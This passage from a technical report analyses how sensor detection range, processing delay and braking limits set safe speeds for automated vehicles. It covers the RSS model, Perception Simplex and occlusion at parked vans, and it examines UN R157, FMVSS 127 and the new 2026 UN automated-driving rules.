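Sensors can also misjudge the distance to a car they have detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a 10 percent distance error realistic for affordable sensors, or 15 m at 150 m. For the example car, an error of 13 m at 130 m would use up more than two-thirds of the 18.9 m available for its delay. They argue that a vehicle driving comfortably stays well clear of the minimum distances, so reasonable errors seldom matter. This is plausible in moving traffic, but there is no such reserve when a stationary car first appears at the edge of the detection range.

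These models treat sideways position errors as more serious than errors in distance. If a stopped vehicle is 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, a sideways error of 5 m can make it appear to be in the lane instead of on the hard shoulder, and the car then has to brake at 3 m/s² or more. The models therefore measure positions relative to lane markings and a detailed map.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS model, cites a later variant called PURSS, which aims to account for uncertainty in machine-learned perception. The RSS formula can be used to estimate how much distance such an allowance adds. If the tracker has followed the front car for five frames, its speed estimate may be off by about 1 m/s, and assuming the worst case adds 4 m to the minimum distance of 65 m. After only two frames, the error is about 4 m/s, and the allowance grows to 16 m.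 This works only for a car that the sensors have detected, because a missed car has no measured speed or position to correct.

### Roads and brakes that vary

RSS also needs values for braking, which vary with the tyres, the road and the car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examine this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study paid for by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. They consider friction, slopes and bends, and point out that two cars can have different grip on the same stretch of road. The front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the one behind, slightly to the side, slides on ice.

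The front car may also brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres or brakes. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² assumed in the earlier example, the 65.4 m gap is 13.9 m too short, and the car behind would hit it at up to 42 km/h.

Koopman and colleagues show how much distance an automated vehicle would need to allow for the worst case in every respect. The results selected here are for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and possible acceleration of 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²).

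| Braking the rear car guarantees | Front car brakes at up to 0.3 g | Front car brakes at up to 1 g | No limit on the front car's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 621 m | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.1 g | 264 m | 338 m | 370 m |
| 0.3 g | 26 m | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6 g | 2 m | 41 m | 72 m |

The last column also gives the distance the rear car needs to stop for a stationary obstacle, since a front car that stops instantly is equivalent to one. This distance is 72 m on a good road. On ice it is ten times as long, far beyond the reliable range of current detectors.

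Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, is infinite, the vehicle has to treat every car in front as stationary. That would block traffic, so they want regulators to set reasonable values. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 also covers what such models may assume about other road users.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, and the original proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. If the rear car brakes harder, the two can collide while both are still moving.

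Suppose a car at 120 km/h approaches a truck travelling at 72 km/h that can brake at no more than 3 m/s², and the car's software uses that limit. The car responds after 0.5 s without accelerating and then brakes at 8 m/s². The RSS formula gives a minimum distance of 19.4 m, but the car needs 29.0 m. At 19.4 m it would hit the truck with a speed difference of 35 km/h, although the formula predicts that it would stop behind the truck. Koopman and colleagues correct this by also calculating the gap at the moment when both vehicles have the same speed, and using the larger distance. The problem arises only when the software assumes that the vehicle in front will brake weakly. If it assumes that the truck might brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives 61 m, which is more than enough.

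One proposal avoids relying on a single worst case by dividing the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it may drive, into small regions called micro-ODDs. One region might be dry, flat motorway at about 55 mph, and another an icy hill. Within each region, engineers can prove a safe distance from fixed limits on friction, slope and braking. The uncertainty is then whether the vehicle has chosen the right region, and it can use prior knowledge to choose, such as the fact that bridges freeze before other roads.

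They acknowledge that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that it is easier to manage this way. A vehicle can also start with cautious rules everywhere, perhaps driving at less than 20 km/h, and go faster as engineers complete proofs for individual regions. The same scheme could define regions by detection distance, so that heavy rain would move the vehicle into a region with a lower speed. A wrong choice of region would still invalidate the proof.

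### A detector with a provable range

The RSS proof assumes that the vehicle already knows about the obstacle. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to extend a guarantee to detection. Their system runs two detectors side by side. The first is part of the ordinary driving software, Apollo in their tests, and uses neural networks, whose errors nobody can yet predict with mathematical certainty. The second is much simpler and checks the lidar data for obstacles that the first has missed. If it finds one that the vehicle might hit before stopping, the system brakes.

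The simple detector examines one vertical column of lidar points at a time, starting with the lowest beam. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the upright rear of a car it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the detector marks the point as part of an obstacle.

A lidar detector that looks for changes in slope can be proved to find any obstacle above a certain height. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope goes from zero to 90° in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, which the detector can't miss. Whether two beams hit the obstacle depends only on its height and distance, the angles of the beams and the height of the lidar. Engineers can therefore calculate the shortest obstacle that the detector is guaranteed to find at each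 distance. The obstacle doesn't have to be identified, because the vehicle only has to avoid the part of the road it occupies, so the software's constant reclassification in Tempe could not affect this detector.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were not too close for the main lidar. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found all of them, but that the label was inaccurate in 153 cases and the detector had split one vehicle into two pieces in the other ten. The result depends partly on their own judgement, and the lidar's range was only 75 m.

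The proven detection distance determines a speed limit through the safe-speed formula from the beginning of the report, with D set to that distance less a small margin and τ to the longest computing delay. In the simulation, the lidar had 32 beams and a declared range of 100 m, the obstacle was 0.75 m high, and the vehicle could brake at 7.5 m/s². The resulting limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a proven detection distance of about 21 m, roughly a fifth of the declared range.

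Bansal and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.01 s, but the worst computing times they measured for the two safety programs add up to 0.048 s. Using 0.048 s lowers the limit only to 63 km/h. Neither delay includes the wait for the sensor or the time braking force takes to build up. With a total delay of 0.5 s, the limit is 52 km/h.

A denser lidar helps much more. The Waymo lidar has 64 beams, and calculations show that the detector is sure to find anything at least 0.5 m high within 75 m. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², a car could stop within that distance from speeds up to 90 km/h.

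In 2,400 simulated runs, a vehicle started at 5 to 40 m/s with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. When the researchers made Apollo miss the obstacle, runs that started below the speed limit ended the same way as runs in which the vehicle braked from the start. Above the limit, more of them ended in collisions.

The guarantee has important exclusions:

- It covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian crossing the road or an oncoming car.
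- It excludes objects below the minimum height, such as a tyre lying flat, if the detector is set to guarantee only car-sized obstacles.
- It assumes that every beam that hits something returns an echo. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can break this assumption, as can rain, fog, smoke and dust.
- It applies to the step that separates obstacles from the road. The later steps, which group the points and filter out noise, are outside the proof.
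- It assumes that messages between programs arrive on time and intact.
- It does not protect against bad decisions about an obstacle that the main software has detected. If a deer jumps into the road, the simple detector can start the braking, but it releases the brakes once the main software detects the deer, even if a collision follows.

Bansal and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. This probably exaggerates the loss, because the rule attributes all weakening of the beam to the air and ignores that the beam also spreads, which limits the range even on a clear day. The rule does, however, make the speed limit depend on the weather, which a fixed declared range would not.

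Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of speed limit for air taxis in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, but replace the fixed worst-case deceleration with a value that the control software updates during flight. A car could do the same for its braking deceleration. Koopman and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle might apply its brakes occasionally to check how well they work.

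### From braking to the objects the vehicle must detect

Perception Simplex starts with a detector and derives a speed. Mori and colleagues go the other way, starting with the speed and deriving what the vehicle has to detect. They count an object as relevant if it could change the set of safe paths open to the vehicle. The method has four steps:

1. Set out what the vehicle must do in each kind of traffic situation, based on German traffic law and the limits of physics.
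2. State how long the vehicle takes to react, and the least braking and acceleration it can guarantee.
3. For each nearby object, assume the worst case for everything unknown, including its future movement, the course of the road and the vehicle's own behaviour before it reacts.
4. If the worst case would require the vehicle to act in any of these situations, the detector must find the object.

The method evaluates each object separately, which is cautious because surrounding traffic may prevent an object's worst possible move. It is meant for testing detectors on recorded data, where it would replace rules that have little to do with braking. The KITTI dataset, for example, scores only objects taller than a certain height in the image, and nuScenes uses a fixed maximum distance for each type of object, which can be ample at 50 km/h but far too short at 120 km/h.

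For a stationary car straight ahead, the requirement reduces to the stopping distance. These are the required detection distances with braking at 5 m/s²:

| Speed | Total delay 0.5 s | Total delay 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 26 m | 40 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 83 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 119 m |
| 120 km/h | 128 m | 161 m |
| 130 km/h | 148 m | 185 m |

Mori and colleagues specify which objects a detector must find, but not how accurately or reliably it must find them. Testers could use their method to disregard a missed car 300 m away, but would still need to limit how often the detector may miss one at 120 m.

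### Adapting speed to detection distance

The table can also serve as a driving rule. The vehicle estimates its reliable detection distance, looks up the highest speed at which it can stop within that distance, and stays below that speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect RSS to lead to similar behaviour in fog, because the affected sensors would report high speeds as dangerous.

The difficulty arises when the detection distance drops suddenly. Suppose the example car drives into heavy rain and its reliable detection distance falls from 130 to 80 m. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², its safe speed drops from 121 to 93 km/h. If it slows from 120 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s², it takes 3.7 s and 110 m to reach the new speed, and over most of that distance it could not stop in time for a stationary car. To avoid this, it would have to brake harder, or use weather data or warnings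 from other vehicles to slow down before it reached the rain.

Applying the rule also requires choosing which obstacles count. A vehicle that detects cars at 130 m and tyres at 40 m can drive at 121 km/h if only cars count, but has to slow to 63 km/h if tyres count too and it can't steer around them. At that speed it would obstruct other traffic on many motorways. It isn't possible to prove mathematically which obstacles are likely or harmful enough to count.

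### Speed beside parked vehicles

The choice is hardest in towns, where a child may step out from behind a parked van. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) calculate how slowly an automated vehicle would have to pass if it always allowed for this. For each parked vehicle, they find the nearest place where a person could stand unseen and the point where that person would step into the automated vehicle's path. The speed limit again follows from the safe-speed formula, with D as the distance to that point, and applies as long as the person could reach the path before the automated vehicle has passed.

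Their main example uses moderate assumptions. The pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s, and the vehicle reacts after 1 s, brakes at 6.5 m/s² and passes a large parked camper van at a distance of 1 m. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the vehicle would have to start slowing about 20 m before the van and stay below 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) for a short stretch.

The limit is so low because the sensors can see past the front of the van only when the vehicle has almost reached it. The formula allows 39 km/h if the possible collision point is 20 m away, 14 km/h at 5 m, and 3 km/h at 1 m. At 1 m, the delay matters more than the braking, since a vehicle moving at 1 m/s travels 1 m during its 1 s reaction time.

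In a second simulation, a vehicle drove down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and passed three camper vans at a distance of only 0.325 m:

| | No allowance for hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit from the formula | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

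Under the extreme assumptions of a slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who run as fast as sprinters, the vehicle almost stops. The moderate assumptions add 12 s over about 140 m of road, and the vehicle brakes uncomfortably before each van. It could still hit someone, because children can run much faster than 1.6 m/s and braking on a winter road may not reach 1 m/s².

Mobileye reached a similar result for very fast pedestrians but rejected it as "too defensive". According to a company document that Graubohm and colleagues quote, a car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s even 5 m away from the parked cars. Mobileye instead uses a test of responsibility. When a pedestrian steps out, the vehicle must stop accelerating, and its average speed from then until the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues note that a vehicle can pass this test only if it is already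 driving slowly, perhaps at less than 10 km/h, so RSS may require much the same caution that Mobileye considers excessive. They also criticise Mobileye for not disclosing the assumptions behind the test or the risk that remains.

How much a worst-case guarantee slows the car therefore depends on the road. On a motorway with a clear view, allowing for a delay of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s lowers the example car's safe speed by only about an eighth. In a street lined with vans, the same caution lowers the average passing speed by about two-thirds.

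Some measures reduce the conflict. A vehicle can keep further away from parked cars where there is room, which Graubohm and colleagues consider the most important precaution. Sensors at its front corners can see around a van earlier than sensors on the roof or behind the windscreen. Cities could also remove parking spaces next to the traffic lane. Where the conflict remains, Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions to accept, because one company's assumption sets the speed of its entire fleet.

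## Sensing delay in vehicle regulations and official tests

In the formal models, someone must choose the braking, the delay and which obstacles count. On public roads, regulators make some of these choices, most specifically in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rule for approving automated lane keeping systems. These level 3 systems drive along a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h without supervision. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over and normally waits at least 10 s before it begins to stop the vehicle itself. At 120 km/h, a stationary car that appears 130 m ahead is only 3.9 s away, so the driver can't be expected to help.

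### Minimum detection ranges

A manufacturer has to declare how far ahead its system can detect other road users, and that distance limits the top speed it may claim. The regulation sets a minimum range for each top speed and assumes braking at 5 m/s². It does not state how much delay it allows for, but this can be calculated from the range and the braking distance. At 100 km/h, the minimum range is 90 m and the braking distance is 77.2 m, which leaves 12.8 m, or 0.46 s of travel, before braking must begin.

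| Top speed | Minimum range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Delay budget | Impact speed with measured delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 27.8 m | 1.09 s | none |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 37.8 m | 0.63 s | 27 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49.4 m | 0.48 s | 36 km/h |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 62.5 m | 0.50 s | 37 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77.2 m | 0.46 s | 41 km/h |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93.4 m | 0.54 s | 39 km/h |
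| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111.1 m | 0.57 s | 39 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130.4 m | 0.54 s | 42 km/h |

The 120 km/h row is the running example. The last column applies the average timings from He and Shi's research vehicle and the slowest brake build-up that UN rules allow. Together, these delays add as much distance as the car travels in 0.92 s at its initial speed, and only the 60 km/h row leaves that much time. With the slow-case timings, even a car that starts at 60 km/h hits the obstacle at 29 km/h.

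A production car may well respond faster than a research vehicle, and it can also brake harder. Under the regulation, any braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, in which the vehicle must use its full braking performance if necessary. From 120 km/h, braking at 5.6 m/s² makes up for the average measured delay and braking at 6.9 m/s² makes up for the slow case, and both are possible on a dry road. The ranges are therefore long enough for a slow system that brakes hard on a dry road, or for a system with a delay of about half a second that never needs more than 5 m/s².

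Because 5 m/s² is out of reach on slippery roads and sensors do not always achieve their full range, the regulation requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual detection range and braking ability, so that it can still stop behind a stationary vehicle. This makes the safe-speed formula a legal requirement. If rain cuts the range to 80 m, the regulation's table allows about 93 km/h, the same speed as the formula gives with a 0.5 s delay. The approval authority's testers must examine and approve the manufacturer's method for adjusting the speed. The regulation doesn't specify how a vehicle should detect that its range has shrunk or that the road is slippery, which is the difficult part.

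### What counts as detection

Detection range is the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal, after allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. This definition is stricter than the one behind the ranges on a sensor's data sheet.

If the words about a control signal mean that the system must have decided to act by the time the car is 130 m away, then sensing, computing and any wait for confirmation all happen earlier, and the 0.57 s has to cover only the brakes. A slow brake build-up of 0.6 s uses about 10 m of the 18.9 m available, so the car stops with 9 m to spare. But its sensors must then detect the stationary car much sooner, at about 151 m with He and Shi's average timings and about 170 m with the slow-case timings.

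On the other reading, 130 m is the distance at which the sensors first detect the obstacle, and the combined delays must fit within 0.57 s. The testing section somewhat supports this reading, since it requires testers to verify the distance at which the sensing system "detects a road user" and does not mention a control signal. Two manufacturers could declare the same 130 m, but their vehicles could begin braking at distances that differ by 20 m or more.

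The system must also continuously check itself for failures and confirm its detection range. The regulation's example is confirming that the system has detected an object at or beyond the declared distance at least once since the vehicle started. Such a check would catch a sensor covered in mud, but it is a weak test of how reliably the system detects distant objects. Suppose a detector finds a car at 130 m in only one frame out of twenty. If the frames were independent and the system processed ten a second, it would have a 95 percent chance of passing this check when a car stayed at that distance for six seconds. A large truck in the next lane might satisfy the check even sooner, although the system might still miss an unlit motorcycle at the same distance.

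### Tests for range and for gaps in detection

Before approval, the authority or its testers check the vehicle's forward range on a closed track. They approach a stationary motorcycle and a stationary pedestrian dummy in the vehicle's own lane, and repeat this with both at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes. These targets are smaller and harder to detect than the stationary car in the running example, so a system that reliably passes at 130 or 150 m has good sensors.

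However, the range test does not require continuous detection. It does not specify how many frames the system must report the target in, how long a gap in detection may last, or how many times the test must be repeated. A system that detected the pedestrian in half of its approaches would have a 50 percent chance of passing a single run. Testers would need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds at least 99 times in 100.

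Other track tests check indirectly whether detection is continuous, because a vehicle that stops detecting an obstacle for too long will hit it. The vehicle must stop for a stationary car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian and a blocked lane, at speeds up to its declared maximum. It must also handle an obstacle partly in the lane, several obstacles in a row and an obstacle on a bend. In another test, a vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals the obstacle.

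On a dry track, these tests allow far more delay than the range table does. The example car has a delay budget of about 2 s if it brakes at 9 m/s², so it could miss many frames in a row without the tests revealing the problem.

The regulation deals with missed detections mainly in a separate clause, under which a single perception malfunction "without failure should not induce" a hazardous event. Here "without failure" means that nothing has broken but the software has misread the scene. The manufacturer has to describe its precautions and convince the testers that they are safe. The clause doesn't define a single malfunction, so a manufacturer could reasonably apply the term to one missed lidar frame or to ten in a row with the same cause, although the example car loses ten times as much distance when it misses ten.

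Another clause forbids the system from ending an emergency manoeuvre unless the risk of collision has disappeared or the driver has switched the system off. Taken literally, the clause requires a vehicle to keep braking if detection flickers and it loses track of an obstacle that is still there. In practice, the software can judge the risk only from its detections, so the clause is useful only if the software distinguishes a clear lane from a missed detection.

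The regulation does count detection time for lane changes. The system must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². It may assume that the other driver starts braking 0.4 s after the lane change begins, but only if it has detected the full width of that vehicle for at least 1 s while the automated vehicle was moving sideways. Otherwise it must assume 1.4 s.

If the system detects no vehicle behind, it must assume that a fast one is just outside its rearward range, travelling at 160 km/h where the speed limit is 130 km/h. The regulation uses the shorter reaction time of 0.4 s for this assumed vehicle, so the example car, changing lanes at 120 km/h, would need a rearward range of about 58 m. Under this rule, an empty sensor reading means only that no vehicle was detected within the sensor's range. Empty readings of the road ahead should be interpreted the same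 way.

Another test checks for false alarms. The vehicle must drive towards an object it can safely run over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, without starting an emergency manoeuvre. Braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 m/s², so a vehicle that brakes for a manhole lid at 4.9 m/s² passes, even though it would lose 35 km/h in two seconds.

The vehicle must carry a recorder that logs events such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions and requests for the driver to take over. The required events do not include lost or late detections, so the recorder alone could not show whether a crash began with one.

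### Vehicles that cut in

For a vehicle that moves into the lane just ahead, the regulation states a delay openly. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, is greater than:

u/(2 × 6) + 0.35 s

Here u is the speed difference in m/s, and the other vehicle is slower and keeps its speed. Multiplying this time by u gives a distance, u²/(2 × 6) + 0.35u, which is the stopping-distance formula with the relative speed, a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 s. If the example car travels at 120 km/h and a car doing 80 km/h cuts in, the system has to avoid a collision whenever the gap is more than 14.2 m.

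The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand, so the system has 1.07 s in all rather than 0.35 s. A brake build-up of 0.6 s uses up 0.3 s of this, which leaves 0.77 s to notice the movement and decide to brake. He and Shi's average of 0.62 s, including the wait for the lidar, fits within that time, but their slow case of 1.19 s does not.

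The 0.72 s starts when the movement becomes visible, whether or not the system has detected it. Like the exposure time in RSS, it counts late detection against the vehicle, so the system has no extra time if its tracker loses the other car as it starts to move over.

Pedestrians are rare on the roads where these systems may operate. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only needs strategies to reduce the potential for a collision.

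### The driver as a benchmark

For situations without a specific rule, the system has to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation includes two mathematical models of such a driver, which approval authorities may use as guidance when deciding which collisions are preventable.

One model describes a driver who reacts to danger, taking 0.4 s to recognise the risk, another 0.75 s to begin braking, and then 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². The other describes a driver who anticipates danger, braking gently as soon as the gap looks too small and harder as the danger grows, up to 6 m/s². This driver reacts in 0.75 s, and deceleration rises at 12.65 m/s³, reaching its maximum in just under half a second.

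The models deal with vehicles that cut in, swerve away or brake suddenly. As an illustration, the table applies their reaction times and hardest braking to a stationary car that comes into view at the minimum detection range:

| Speed | Minimum range | Stopping distance, reacting driver | Stopping distance, anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 42 m | 40 m |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 53 m | 51 m |
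| 80 km/h | 60 m | 65 m | 63 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 77 m | 77 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 91 m | 92 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 106 m | 108 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 121 m | 125 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 138 m | 144 m |

Both model drivers stop within the minimum range at 60 km/h and from 110 km/h upwards. In the latter case, they react more slowly than the range table assumes but make up for it by braking harder. Between 70 and 100 km/h, they need 1 to 5 m more than the minimum range, so a system with only that range has to react faster or brake harder than they do.

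Real drivers can usually see beyond these distances. The driver in San Antonio had a clear view of the stationary Honda for 396 m. On a straight, empty motorway, a careful driver would notice a stationary car long before it was 130 m away and slow down gently. A system with the minimum range therefore does worse than the benchmark, unless the comparison starts when the obstacle enters the system's range. In sudden cut-ins, the model drivers react more slowly than a good automated system. Under the regulation, such systems are expected to avoid some collisions that the model drivers could not.

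The models also determine which collisions are acceptable under the regulation. Under the guidance, a situation is avoidable for the reacting driver if braking below 5 m/s² is enough, difficult if harder braking is needed, and unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² is not enough. In unavoidable situations, the manufacturer only has to show that the system does not unreasonably change its strategy, for example by switching itself off. If the example car follows two seconds behind a car that swerves around a stationary one at the last moment, the model driver cannot stop in time. This kind of crash is also acceptable under RSS.

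### How the ranges came about

The first version of the regulation covered speeds only up to 60 km/h. In September 2020, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). France, Italy, the Netherlands, China, the United Kingdom and several others were broadly in favour. Switzerland called the increase counterproductive because it was still adapting its traffic rules to the 60 km/h version. Japan, Canada and the United States also did not support it and wanted the work to follow the UN's general plan for automated vehicles.

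France backed the work but objected in February 2021 that the drafting group had not discussed technical details such as deceleration and tyre performance. Owners replace tyres during a vehicle's life and may fit winter tyres that grip differently. A range table based on a single deceleration cannot account for these differences in grip.

By September 2021, the drafting group was combining the forward ranges with strategies for slowing down when braking or detection is impaired, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary of its status report. The rules allowing higher speeds took effect in January 2023 and included both the range table and the duty to adapt speed. The duty resolves the French objection in principle, but it depends on the vehicle being able to determine how well its tyres grip.

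The 46 m required at 60 km/h allows about twice as much delay as any row from 80 km/h upwards. It also matches the stopping distance for a 0.5 s delay and gentler braking of 3.7 m/s². If the original drafters calculated it that way, the higher rows are based on a similar delay but harder braking. The regulation gives no derivation, so this is only a guess.

Countries that apply the regulation must accept approvals for the original 60 km/h version until September 2027 if those approvals were first issued before September 2023.

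### Emergency braking and driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking backs up a driver, so regulators specify the test result and leave the sensor range to the manufacturer. The US standard, FMVSS 127, covers cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the system to work at speeds up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead.

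The car has to avoid a stopped vehicle from speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. In the tests between 80 and 100 km/h, a test driver also applies the brakes, but too gently to stop in time. A car that takes 1 s to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 53 m to stop from 80 km/h, less than half the range in the running example. The same car would need 142 m to stop from 145 km/h. The standard requires the system to operate at that speed, but no test measures how much it slows the car.

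The darkness tests use pedestrian dummies, once with the headlights on low beam and once on high beam. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight. A car could therefore pass every test without having to stop for an unlit car at night, even though the standard's speed range includes the speeds of the Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

NHTSA included two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in roadworks, a strong radar reflector. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver. That is half the deceleration that the UN lane-keeping test permits for a manhole lid. Two scenarios cannot show how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. A system that misjudged one harmless object in a hundred would pass one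 run of each test 98 percent of the time. With five confusing objects per kilometre, as in the earlier invented example, it would brake needlessly every 20 km on average.

The rule is due to apply to most manufacturers from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move that date to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule.

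NHTSA's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, emergency braking had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the false-alarm requirements could change too. The rule's future was already uncertain because a court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

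Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, says that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

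The 90 percent figure is consistent with NHTSA's test results, since a car can have emergency braking that fails at 80 km/h or in the dark. The stronger argument is that if current cars struggle to stop for a pedestrian at night with a driver as backup, an automated vehicle without a driver needs evidence that its sensors do better.

UN Regulation 152, the international rule for emergency braking in cars and vans, allows some late braking. A car approaching a stationary vehicle must avoid it from speeds up to 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. At 5 m/s², the minimum emergency deceleration the rule requires, slowing from 60 to 35 km/h takes 18 m, while a full stop takes 28 m. A system that starts braking 1.1 s before it would reach the obstacle therefore complies.

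The UN rule also allows up to 10 percent of the test runs with cars and pedestrians to fail, which in effect tolerates some missed or late detections. The US standard requires a car to avoid contact in every run, which is one reason it is harder to meet, even at similar speeds.

UN Regulation 171, which covers level 2 driver assistance, makes the driver responsible for noticing what the sensors miss and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Its protection against late detection therefore depends on driver monitoring, which classified a distracted driver as attentive in both Ford crashes.

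### Rules for automated driving systems

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover much more than lane keeping on motorways, and come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, such as the EU's members, the United Kingdom and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write the rules into their own law, including the United States, Canada and China.

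Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

Neither text sets a minimum detection range or a maximum permissible delay. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with prescribing a single performance figure. The benchmark is again a competent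 and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

Leaving out the figures is reasonable because a delivery robot at 25 km/h, a city taxi and a motorway truck need very different detection ranges, and one table for all of them would be too strict for some and too lax for others. As a result, the delay budget appears only in the manufacturer's safety case. To support a top speed of 120 km/h, a thorough safety case would have to give the reliable detection distance for each kind of obstacle, the slowest likely response and the worst road on which the vehicle may drive. A weaker one might give only a declared range and an average delay. Whether an authority accepts the weaker case will depend on its assessors.

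The guidance for assessors was still being developed in late 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a document before the forum in November explains how to interpret the rules, including how to structure a safety case and how to prove that a vehicle meets the requirements. In September, the United Kingdom had pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. GlobalAutoRegs lists this among the topics for a second phase of work, together with a Japanese paper on systems in which one neural network handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a system may never produce an explicit list of detected objects, which would make its detection range hard to state.

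Which obstacles a vehicle must respond to is also undecided. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures asked for animals to count as road users. Some delegates wondered whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question. The draft already lists animal behaviour among the situations a vehicle may meet. Including foxes among the obstacles would lower a motorway vehicle's safe speed much as including tyres would.

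Monitoring on the road could show whether a safety case was right. The European Commission has tested indicators of crash risk on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. But a vehicle can calculate these measures only for objects it has detected. If it drives past an undetected stationary car, the measures show nothing unusual. Monitoring for late detection therefore needs a second source, such as later analysis of the raw sensor recordings.

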